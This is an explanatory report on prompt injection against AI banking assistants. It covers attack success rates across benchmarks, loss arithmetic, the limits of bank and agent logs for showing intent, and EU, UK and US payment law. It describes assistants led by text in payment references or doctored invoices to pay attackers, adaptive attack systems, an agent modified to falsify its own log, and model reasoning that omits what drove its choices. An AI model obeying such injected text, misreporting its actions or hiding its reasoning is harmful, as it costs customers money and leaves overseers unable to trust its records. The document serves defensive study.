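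The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. AgentDojo also measures how many tasks the agent completes correctly, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because a weaker model could accept the attacker's instruction but fail to complete the transfer. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model resists injection or that it isn't capable enough to carry out the injected instruction.

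Many of the banking tasks appear to resemble Ana's invoice. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later project that generates new attacks for AgentDojo, labels only 4 of the 16 tasks as fully specified. It labels 11 as "param-open", which seems to mean that the customer chooses the action but leaves the agent to find a detail, such as the payee or the amount. An attacker who can change that detail doesn't have to make the agent do anything unusual.

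AgentDojo's usual attack is limited as a test because it uses a fixed template, with an instruction to do the attacker's task before the user's. Anyone who trains a model can see the template in advance, whereas a real attacker would try something else when it failed.

### Success rates for current models

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) automated that kind of persistence in *AUTOPI*. Their system, AutoPI, starts from a list of 132 ways to construct an injection. For each AgentDojo case, one model writes an attack of each type, and the system runs the agent to test it. When an attack fails, the same model diagnoses the failure and tries again, up to 529 attempts per case in the fullest version.

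Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current Anthropic model, the fixed template succeeded in 4 of 97 cases and AutoPI's fullest version in 6. The percentages show that all six were among the 57 cases in banking, travel and the messaging app Slack, rather than the 40 in email, calendars and files. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the template succeeded in 10.4% of 949 cases and AutoPI's most successful strategy in 68.2%. A rival system, which trains an attacking model beforehand, reached 84.1%, so testing Qwen only with the template would have understated the danger by a factor of about eight.

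These numbers come from tests that favoured the attacker. AutoPI receives the user's request and a transcript of every failed attempt, and neither Haiku nor Qwen had any extra defences. Damianakis and Psounis say that their figures do not estimate the risk in real use. However, Qwen also wrote the attacks, and a stronger model might have done better against Haiku. The researchers did not attack the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because it would have cost too much.

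For stronger models, the figures come mainly from the companies that make them. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that resistance to prompt injection had improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of agent safety it tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test from Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

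Zero successes out of 129 is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet in practice, a true rate of up to about 3/129, or 2.3%, could plausibly have produced no successes. They are not a random sample, and attackers will look for whatever the scenarios left out. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example of this from Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general adaptive attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, but it underused one technique available to it, which imitates the structure of a conversation. When the testers restricted the attacker to that technique, it succeeded in 64%.

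| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo, fixed template | 1 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo, AutoPI | 529 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's general adaptive attacker | 150 | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, fixed template | 1 | 10.4% |
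| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, AutoPI's most successful strategy | 601 | 68.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, attacker trained beforehand | 41 | 84.1% |

The table shows how much a bank's choice of model matters. Rates from different tests are not comparable, however, so it does not show that Opus 5 is six times as safe as a model that scored 12% on another test. A bank also cannot assume that each new model will be safer than the last. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and it points to comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Then, in September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

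The number of attempts matters as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with a hundred it was 63%. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been

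1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The observed rate is close to this at ten attempts and far below it at a hundred. Some combinations of task and attack evidently succeeded much more easily than others. More attempts mostly help an attacker find these weak spots, so having fewer of them makes a model much safer. Software around the model can also help. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

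Success rates show a similar spread between models when the attackers are human. In the Gray Swan contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they needed to produce, so the researchers call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though customers may use them with it on. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions among the harms its scenarios cover.

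### Small rates and large numbers

A success rate of 0.1% sounds close to safe. To see what it would mean for a bank, call each occasion on which an assistant reads text with an injected payment instruction a *poisoned reading*. The expected number of bad payments is then

payments = poisoned readings × success rate × share that later checks let through.

At a bank like Ana's, which makes no further check, the last factor is close to 1. A million poisoned readings at 0.1% would produce 1,000 payments of €480 each, and customers would lose €480,000. If the bank asked for confirmation, fewer payments would go through. How many fewer would depend on how carefully customers read the screen.

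The 0.1% is an illustration, but a reasonable one. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of scenarios after 15 attempts, which implies an average success rate of 0.13% to 2% per attempt, depending on whether one attempt or all fifteen worked in those scenarios. Those attacks were designed for a test, and an attacker who knows only Ana's account number would probably do worse.

The attacker's costs are also very low. A million one-cent transfers cost €10,000 before any fees. If each success brings in €480, the attacker breaks even when one reading in 48,000 leads to a payment, a rate of about 0.002%. An account that sent a million one-cent transfers would attract attention, so the attacker would have to use many accounts or send far fewer transfers. An instruction on a web page avoids both the cost per transfer and the suspicious account activity, because any number of agents can read the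 page at no extra cost to its owner.

The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent, and they probably aren't. A bank's customers may all be using the same model with the same standing instructions. An attacker could open an account there, send it small transfers with different wordings and ask the assistant for summaries until one worked, then send that wording to other customers. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that a wording that works in one setting often works in others. A bank with an average rate of 0.1% might therefore see almost no bad payments for months, then many in the days between the discovery of a new wording and the fix.

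## Why bank and assistant logs do not show whose intent it was

When Ana finds a €480 transfer she doesn't recognise, she calls her bank, which looks up the payment. Banks normally record how and when the customer logged in, the session and device that sent the order, the network address, the payee, the amount and the time. A thief with a stolen password often leaves a trace in these fields, such as a new phone or a foreign network address. An injected instruction leaves no such trace, because the order came from Ana's phone.

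### One record, two histories

Suppose Ana opens her bank's app at 9:02, and the app's assistant creates a transfer at 9:06. In one version, she has hired a new plumber and types his account number and the amount into the chat. In the other, she asks for a summary of her spending, and the assistant follows an instruction that a stranger wrote in a payment reference.

| Field in the bank's record | Ana asked for the payment | A stranger's text caused it |
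|---|---|---|
| Login | Fingerprint, 9:02 | Fingerprint, 9:02 |
| Session | Valid, opened at login | Valid, opened at login |
| Device | Ana's usual phone | Ana's usual phone |
| Network address | Her home connection | Her home connection |
| Order created by | The bank's assistant | The bank's assistant |
| Payee | New, and the name matches the account | New, and the name matches the account |
| Amount | €480.00 | €480.00 |
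| Time | 9:06 | 9:06 |

The two account numbers would differ, but that helps only if the bank already knows something about one of the accounts, such as an earlier fraud report. The histories differ in what Ana typed into the chat, and a payment record has no field for that. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, describes the same gap. Traditional logs record that a payment was executed without clearly linking it to what the user wanted or approved.

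As with the session token, what counts is how likely the record is under each history:

odds of injection after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | injected) ÷ P(record | genuine).

Neither probability has to be high. A transfer of exactly €480 at 9:06 is improbable in both histories, but if it is equally improbable in both, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

The table compares the injected payment with a genuine payment to a *new* payee. The record carries a little information if the comparison is instead with all genuine payments customers make through assistants. If one in ten of those goes to a new payee and every injected payment does, the likelihood ratio is 10. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the payment was injected then rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is still far too low for the bank to tell Ana what happened.

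Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this point without probabilities. An auditor who must never give a wrong verdict on a claim such as "a person approves every external email" has to answer "undecidable" if the same records fit both a history in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Either definite verdict would be wrong in one of those histories.

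### What a fraud alarm would add

A bank can act on suspicion without proof. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 agent payments comes from an injection, and that the bank has an alarm that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. These figures are assumptions, and the alarm is probably more accurate than one a bank could build from the fields in the table.

In a million agent payments there are 100 injected ones, and the alarm flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine payments. The chance that a flagged payment is an injected one is therefore

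80 ÷ (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%.

A flagged payment is eighty times as likely to be an injection as a payment picked at random, yet about 125 of every 126 flagged payments are genuine. Even if the alarm caught all 100 injections, only about 1% of flagged payments would be injections, because genuine payments are so common that even a low false alarm rate flags many of them. For half of the flagged payments to be injections, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 genuine payments to about 1 in 12,500.

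The alarm may still be worth having, even though the bank should expect almost every payment it flags as an injection to be a false positive. Stopping 80 transfers of €480 saves €38,400, or about €3.80 for each flagged payment, so the alarm saves money if checking a flagged payment costs less than that.

A customer's complaint changes the odds much more. Ignoring other kinds of fraud, suppose customers dispute 90% of injected payments and 1 in 1,000 genuine ones. Of the flagged payments, they would dispute 72 injected ones and about 10 genuine ones, so a payment that is both flagged and disputed is about 88% likely to be an injection. But that estimate depends mostly on the customer's word, and a dishonest customer can also dispute a genuine payment to get the money back. Payment law determines who has to prove what in such a dispute.

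### When software does the typing

Banks also watch how customers behave during a session. Faulkner writes that banks can spot traditional bots by their timing, their navigation and the fact that they do not run on the customer's device. Fraud software can also look at typing rhythm and mouse movements. An assistant removes most of this evidence. If it is part of the bank's app, Ana types a question and never fills in a payment form. If it runs in her browser, software clicks through the form whether or not she wanted the payment.

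Connection data is a poor way to tell whether the customer or an agent made a request. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent* that an agent on the customer's own computer uses the customer's home connection and an ordinary browser type. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that ordinary Chrome has the same connection fingerprint (the technical pattern of its requests) as several automated set-ups.

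Agents do behave differently from people on a web page, though. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post on a forum. Some agents pasted text into fields all at once, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on behaviour like this detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a web security company, detected one.

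*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that classify sessions only as human or bot. Three of them misclassified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding an "agent" category removed these errors. The detectors relied mainly on the continuous stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces and browser-control software does not. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agents did ordinary web tasks, so real customers may be harder to distinguish from agents than this result suggests.

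A bank can use that clue to detect an agent, but not to tell whose instruction the agent followed. The software clicks the same way whether it is paying Ana's plumber or an attacker, so even a perfect agent detector would not help the bank tell which agent payments were injected. The clue could also mislead a bank whose fraud models were trained on human sessions. Faulkner expects such models both to block agents that customers sent and to approve activity they should have stopped.

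The payment itself is little more help, since a few hundred euros to a new payee looks ordinary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes monitoring that looks for unusual sequences of tool calls. A transfer made while the assistant was summarizing spending would be unusual. Only whoever runs the assistant can see that sequence, so Ana's bank can monitor its own assistant this way but not an outside agent.

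### What US banks have found

Mills reported for Axios in October 2026 that major US banks had found outside agents in customer accounts. Customers had usually given these agents their logins, which most banks prohibit. Some agents had also contacted call centres. According to Mills's unnamed sources, many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity.

Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to people familiar with the matter, but denies having seen rogue ones. There may have been none, or the bank may have been unable to recognise them, so its denial is only as informative as its detection is reliable. Other banks' reports of agents that seemed to act on their own are open to the same doubt. If a bank cannot tell whether a user directed the activity, it cannot be sure that a strange transfer was not what the customer asked for.

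Survey figures are consistent with Mills's sources. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a poll of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and Britain, in which 52% of the banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, against about 40% of organisations on average. Faulkner's company, Darwinium, ran the poll and sells a remedy. The poll also found that 48% of respondents let legitimate agents in by default and rely on later monitoring, so the quality of their records matters.

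### What the assistant's log can settle

The assistant's software can record the customer's messages, the text that the tools fetched and the model's tool calls, which the bank's payment record leaves out. For Ana's unrequested payment, an investigator would find a question about spending, a list of transactions and then a call that created a transfer. If she had given no standing instruction in an earlier conversation, the investigator would know that she had not asked for a payment. The investigator could also search for the payee's account number and find it in the reference of the one-cent transfer.

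In the invoice case, the log would show that Ana asked for a payment and named no account. If it also included the text the software extracted from the PDF, the investigator would see both account numbers and that the tool call used the one invisible on the page. A log with only the PDF's name would be much less useful, especially if the file was no longer available.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this kind of investigation on saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. They selected 64 actions, each with one value to trace, such as a recipient's account number. They asked whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited as the basis for its action. A program could answer these questions from the preserved records by matching exact text.

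Language models were less careful investigators. The agents had cited their sources by short labels such as "in-3", and in one condition the researchers withheld the table that linked labels to records. Claude Sonnet still found every earlier record that contained the value. In 28 cases, however, it should have reported that there was insufficient evidence to identify the agent's citation. It gave a definite answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those guesses were right. A right guess may be good enough for a developer fixing a bug, but in a dispute over money the other side can ask for the evidence, so the log has to include the table.

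### Why the log does not show what moved the model

Finding an attacker's text in the log does not prove that the text caused the payment. The inference is easy in Ana's spending summary, because nothing else in the conversation called for a transfer. It is harder to make for the steered purchase. If the seller whose listing contained the planted text also had the best price for running shoes, the agent might have chosen that seller anyway, and the log would look the same.

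Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but these written steps can omit what drove the answer, according to evidence reviewed in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to a question as a hint and compared the model's choices with and without it. When the hint changed the choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from 2025, and some researchers think such tests overstate the problem. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found cases, without planted hints, in which a model's reasoning omitted important parts of its decision.

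The sources an agent cites for its actions can fail in the same way. In a side test by Yun and colleagues, four attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded, all in one bill-paying task. Each time, the agent did not cite the record containing the attacker's text as a source for its first unauthorised action. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an investigator who followed the agent's citations could miss the injection.

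A better method is to run the agent again with the suspect text removed. Suppose that with the planted listing the agent picks that seller in 90 of 100 reruns, and without it in 60 of 100. The text made the difference in at least 30 of the 90 purchases, and in at most 40, because the agent picks another seller only 40 times without it. So the chance that the text caused Ana's purchase is between 33% and 44%, and more reruns would not narrow that range.

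Reruns also need the same model, settings and tools, and even then the event may not recur. Yun and colleagues found one unauthorised action suitable for this test. It did not recur in two reruns without the suspect text, but it did not recur in two unchanged reruns either, so they could not tell whether the text had caused it.

Even a reliable measure of how much outside text influenced a payment would not show whether the customer intended it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, and the result *should* influence the transfer. The researchers built 24 cases and scored how strongly each action depended on outside text. When they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and changed nothing else,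 the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it moved further than when they changed the payee from Alice to an attacker.

Ana has this problem with invoices. The account number comes from the PDF whether the PDF is genuine or doctored, so tracing what influenced the payment leads back to the PDF in both cases.

Some defences nevertheless use influence to decide which actions to block. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, tests whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less control over it. Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank that used such a test to decide disputes would do no better than guessing on cases like these.

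Other tools look for the injected passage itself. *PIShield* (2025) describes one, PromptLocate, that marks the malicious instruction in a text, and notes that an investigator must first establish that malicious text influenced the output. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for planted instructions in the sources an agent can reach, but it was designed for developers to use before release. It could show Ana's bank that payment references are a dangerous source, but it was not built to show what happened at 9:06.

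### Who holds the log, and who can trust it

Ana's bank runs its own assistant, so it can keep the log. With an outside assistant, the provider may hold the log, or it may be on Ana's own computer. The bank may have no contract with the provider and no easy way to demand the data. Whoever holds the log may also have an interest in its contents. An assistant company may want to avoid blame for a bad payment. A bank that built its own assistant may want the same, and Ana then has to trust the bank's log.

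A common proposal is to make logs tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry must either break the chain or recompute everything after it. If an outside party keeps a copy of a recent hash, they can detect the recomputation too.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that a hash chain gives little protection against the party that writes the log. They modified a coding agent so that it falsified its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it only shows that nobody changed the record after the software wrote it.

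The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Some records were incomplete even without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used coding agent left tool calls out of its record without any warning. Careful reading did not reliably reveal alterations. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, the best-performing of three models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

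Comparing the record with a separate one worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the agent's control, of what passed between the agent and the model. Using this ledger, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The agents in the study wrote code, but the method does not depend on the task.

The bank's record can be used to check only part of the assistant's log. If the log omitted the €480 transfer, the bank would notice, because its own system carried out the transfer. But the bank's payment record would not show that the log had omitted the stranger's reference or added a message in which Ana asked for the payment. The model's provider, if it is a different company from the assistant's developer, could supply a second record of what went into the model. In the coding runs where Dai and colleagues could check, the provider's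 stored copy of every call matched their ledger exactly.

A genuine log can also mislead an investigator. A customer could have a friend send a one-cent transfer with an injected instruction, let the assistant pay an accomplice, and then ask the bank for the money back. Every log entry would be accurate, so the bank would have to look for links between the customer and the accounts of the friend and the accomplice, as it would with any staged fraud.

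A trustworthy log also contains sensitive data. Ana's includes a month of purchases and the words other people wrote in their payment references. An outside assistant might also have read her email and medical bills before it paid the plumber. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete agent log a high-value target because it may hold the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data. The people who sent Ana money have not agreed to have their words logged or disclosed. Ana may decide not to dispute the €480 payment if she has to hand over the whole log.

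### The minimum record

For one disputed payment, the following records would be enough for an investigator to answer most of the questions that can be answered from records, without everything the assistant has ever processed. The list draws on the record types that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose and on the gaps that Zhao and Yun and colleagues found.

| What to keep | What an investigator could learn from it |
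|---|---|
| The customer's exact words, including any standing instructions | Whether she asked for a payment, and which details she gave |
| Outside text exactly as the model received it, with its source | Where the account number and the amount first appeared |
| Every tool call with all its values, and the result | What the assistant ordered |
| What any approval screen displayed, and the customer's response | Whether the bank showed her this payee and amount |
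| The tools and limits in force at the time | Whether the assistant had permission |
| The versions of the model, its standing instructions and its tools | What to use in a rerun |
| An identifier that also appears in the bank's payment record | Which conversation led to this payment |

A party other than the assistant's operator should hold a copy of the customer's words and the outside text, or at least their hashes. Hashes help with privacy because that party can later confirm that a document is the original without having read it. But they are useless if the original is gone, so somebody must keep the text for as long as a customer can raise a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that even a hash reveals when an interaction took place, and that companies sharing an identifier can use it to follow a customer's activity across their services.

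Both of Ana's cases could be settled from this record, because the customer's words are clear in each. The record would not show what she meant by "handle my bills", and an approval on file would not show that she had read the screen. Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that cannot be determined even with complete records.

No current standard requires a record that shows whose intent was behind a payment. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Whether a payment assistant is high-risk depends on its use. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Two more detailed standards on AI logging, one international and one European, were still awaiting approval in September 2026.

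Several drafts submitted to the IETF propose formats for agent records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained log of an agent's actions and their outcomes, with optional signatures. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's conversations, which would cover the customer's words. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and these drafts create no obligations.

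An IETF working group backs another draft, on identity management for AI agents, which requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao found that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet that minimum with an entry for "create transfer" and no account number, and Ana's investigator would learn less from it than from the bank's own record.

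## When payment law treats a payment as authorised

Even with a complete record of Ana's conversation with her assistant, who loses the €480 depends on whether the payment was legally authorised. Legal authorisation is separate from the technical permission that let the assistant create a transfer. In general, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears the loss on an authorised one unless some other rule protects her. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a payment caused by an injected instruction. Lawmakers wrote the existing rules with stolen cards and passwords in mind, and some of those rules fit an assistant badly.

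### Consent under EU law

The EU's main law on payment authorisation is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which member states implement through national law. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the bank agree on the form of consent, and one consent can cover a series of payments. The directive treats authentication separately.

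Ana's unrequested payment looks unauthorised under this test, because she asked only for a summary of her spending and didn't consent to any payment. Her bank's best argument is its contract, under which any order the assistant sends in an open session might count as consent in the agreed form. But a form is only a way of expressing consent. Even if a customer and a bank agree that a signature authorises a cheque, a forged signature isn't the customer's consent.

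The redirected payment is a closer case, because Ana did tell the assistant to pay a €480 invoice. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, expects disputes over agents to focus on whether the customer authorised every element of the transaction, including the specific payee. If authorisation must cover the payee, Ana authorised a payment to her plumber but not the one the bank made.

The bank would reply that Ana told the assistant to follow the document, which contained the attacker's account number. In ordinary invoice fraud, the victim types in the criminal's number and so consents to a transfer to that account. The bank could add that it would be odd if Ana had a better claim because she left the typing to software. But the invoice fraud victim chose the account, even if a lie led to the choice, whereas Ana did not enter the number and could not have seen it.

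### Proof and refunds under PSD2

If Ana denies having authorised the payment, Article 72 requires her bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and entered in the accounts. It must also prove that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected the payment. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking login, is not necessarily enough in itself to prove that she authorised the payment. The word "necessarily" means that a court may still find the records convincing. They should carry little weight when either the customer or a stranger could have produced the same entries.

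The rule on deficiencies could matter a great deal when the bank supplies the assistant. An assistant that follows payment instructions in a stranger's transaction reference seems to be a deficient service, and the bank would have to explain why it gave such references to a model with a transfer tool. If Ana used an outside assistant, however, the bank's own service may have worked as designed. No court appears to have decided whether being vulnerable to prompt injection counts as a deficiency under this rule.

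Ana must report the payment without undue delay once she learns of it, and within 13 months. If the payment was unauthorised, Article 73 requires the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority.

Under Article 74, a customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss when somebody uses a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. This seems unlikely to apply to Ana, whose phone never left her hands, and even if it did, she would not owe the €50 if she could not have detected the misappropriation beforehand. She would bear the whole loss if she had acted fraudulently, or if she had intentionally or through gross negligence broken the terms for using the instrument or failed to keep her credentials safe.

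That last rule could apply to a customer who uses an outside assistant. If she types her banking password into the assistant's browser, against the bank's terms, she has arguably failed to keep it safe. She could answer that PSD2 requires such terms to be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and that many careful people now use these assistants. Whether sharing a login with a well-known assistant is gross negligence is also undecided.

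Ana may be entitled to a refund even if she was grossly negligent. If a bank does not require strong customer authentication, which is a check with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Ana's bank checked her fingerprint at login and asked for nothing more when the transfer went out, although EU rules normally require authentication to be linked to the specific amount and payee. If a court found the login insufficient, the bank would have to refund her, but only if the payment was unauthorised.

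A business has less protection. Under Article 61, it can agree with its bank that Articles 72 and 74 do not apply, so the contract may determine who must prove what and how much of a loss the business bears. Article 61 does not let them set aside the basic requirement of consent or the bank's duty to refund unauthorised payments. Member states may treat very small businesses as consumers.

Some providers of outside assistants may need a licence. PSD2 regulates payment initiation service providers, companies that place payment orders with a customer's bank on the customer's behalf. Ashurst, another law firm, asks whether an agent's provider would have to become one. These companies must identify themselves to the bank for every payment and must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. If a company's model swapped the plumber's account for the attacker's, the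 company would seem to have broken that rule. If the payment was unauthorised, Ana's bank would refund her first, then recover the money from the company if the company was liable. These rules are less useful when an assistant clicks through the bank's website under Ana's login, because the bank may not know that another company is involved.

### What the new EU regulation would change

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption but not yet law. Berryman (2026), a payments specialist, reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to hold its second reading. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so late 2028 at the earliest.

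The provisions on consent, proof and refunds in the April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would improve Ana's position, although they do not mention AI agents. The bank would have to prove that the payment was *authorised*, where the wording in PSD2 is "authenticated". Proof of authentication, even strong authentication, would not necessarily be enough. Before concluding that Ana had authorised the payment, the bank would have to ask her what happened, and it could not treat her silence alone as proof against her.

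Under the text, a transaction is also not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. Ana would argue that the attacker modified her invoice payment and initiated the other one. The bank could answer that the attacker only wrote some words and that the assistant created both orders. The text's example, someone using fraudulently obtained credentials, involves more direct interference, so the outcome is uncertain.

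Consumers would also gain a right to a refund for payments they did authorise, if someone posing as their bank, through channels such as the bank's phone number or app, manipulated them into paying. They would have to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and would lose the right if they were grossly negligent. Neither of Ana's payments would qualify, because the attacker manipulated her assistant and never dealt with her. But the rule might protect a customer who paid because of a phishing message like the one researchers got bunq's assistant to display.

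It might also protect Ana if a caller spoofing the bank's number persuaded her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She would then have a clear route to a refund even though she meant to make the payment. Her claim for a prompt-injected payment, which she never meant to make, would still depend on an untested reading of "authorised".

A merchant might try to avoid strong authentication for an agent's card purchase by labelling it a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), the category for charges such as subscriptions. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that the Council's position does not allow this when the customer asked for the purchase, because the customer then triggered the payment. Card messages have a code that a merchant could use for an agent's purchase, but the code records only how the sender describes the payment.

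### Three sets of US rules

In the US, Regulation E governs transfers from a consumer's bank account. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The full definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, describes an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, so a banking login can be one.

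The US law firm Goodwin, which advises many financial technology companies, considers the position between customers and banks largely settled. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says that a customer who shares a login with another person or an AI bears the consequences, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had been told that the access was withdrawn. The law presumes that a transfer is authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. On this reading, an American customer who gave an outside assistant her login would bear the loss from both of Ana's payments.

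That reading is persuasive when an assistant makes a mistake, such as sending €480 when the customer said €48. It is less secure for an injection, because Goodwin does not discuss a stranger who takes control of the agent. The exception covers a transfer initiated by a *person* with the access device, and software is not a legal person, so a court would have to decide who initiated the transfer:

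- If it was the company that runs the assistant, the exception probably applies, because the customer gave that company access.
- If it was the stranger who wrote the instruction, the transfer is unauthorised. The customer gave the stranger neither access nor authority.
- If the assistant is only the customer's tool, she initiated the transfer herself and it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer.

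The case for a refund is stronger if the bank runs the assistant, as Ana's bank does, because she has not given her login to an outsider. Regulation E's definition of unauthorised transfers also excludes transfers that the bank itself initiates. To use that exclusion, a bank would have to argue that it moved a customer's money on its own initiative, which would do little to help it refuse a refund.

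Credit cards come under Regulation Z. According to Goodwin, a card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the customer's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone has permission to act for her, even if she has privately set narrower limits. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. If Ana had connected a shopping agent to her card, a purchase it made because of a prompt injection could therefore count as authorised.

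However, a cardholder can also dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A developer whose agent paid $3 by credit card for a fake licence key could use this right without showing who intended the purchase. It would help less with the steered purchase of running shoes if the shoes arrived as described and Ana kept them. Goodwin says the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes, and worries that customers will use them to get out of purchases they simply regret.

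Business payments and all wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in much the same form. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody at the business authorised it. Suppose Ana ran an American bakery and had agreed that a login with a phone code was enough for transfers. The bakery would probably bear the loss from both payments, including the one it never requested. Its best argument would be that a single check at login is not commercially reasonable once a bank lets software place orders, but that argument is also untested.

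### Tricked customers and tricked assistants in the UK

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 came from PSD2 and keep its approach to proof. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal database, recorded use of a payment instrument is not in itself necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised a payment. Ana's argument that she never consented would therefore be much the same as in the EU.

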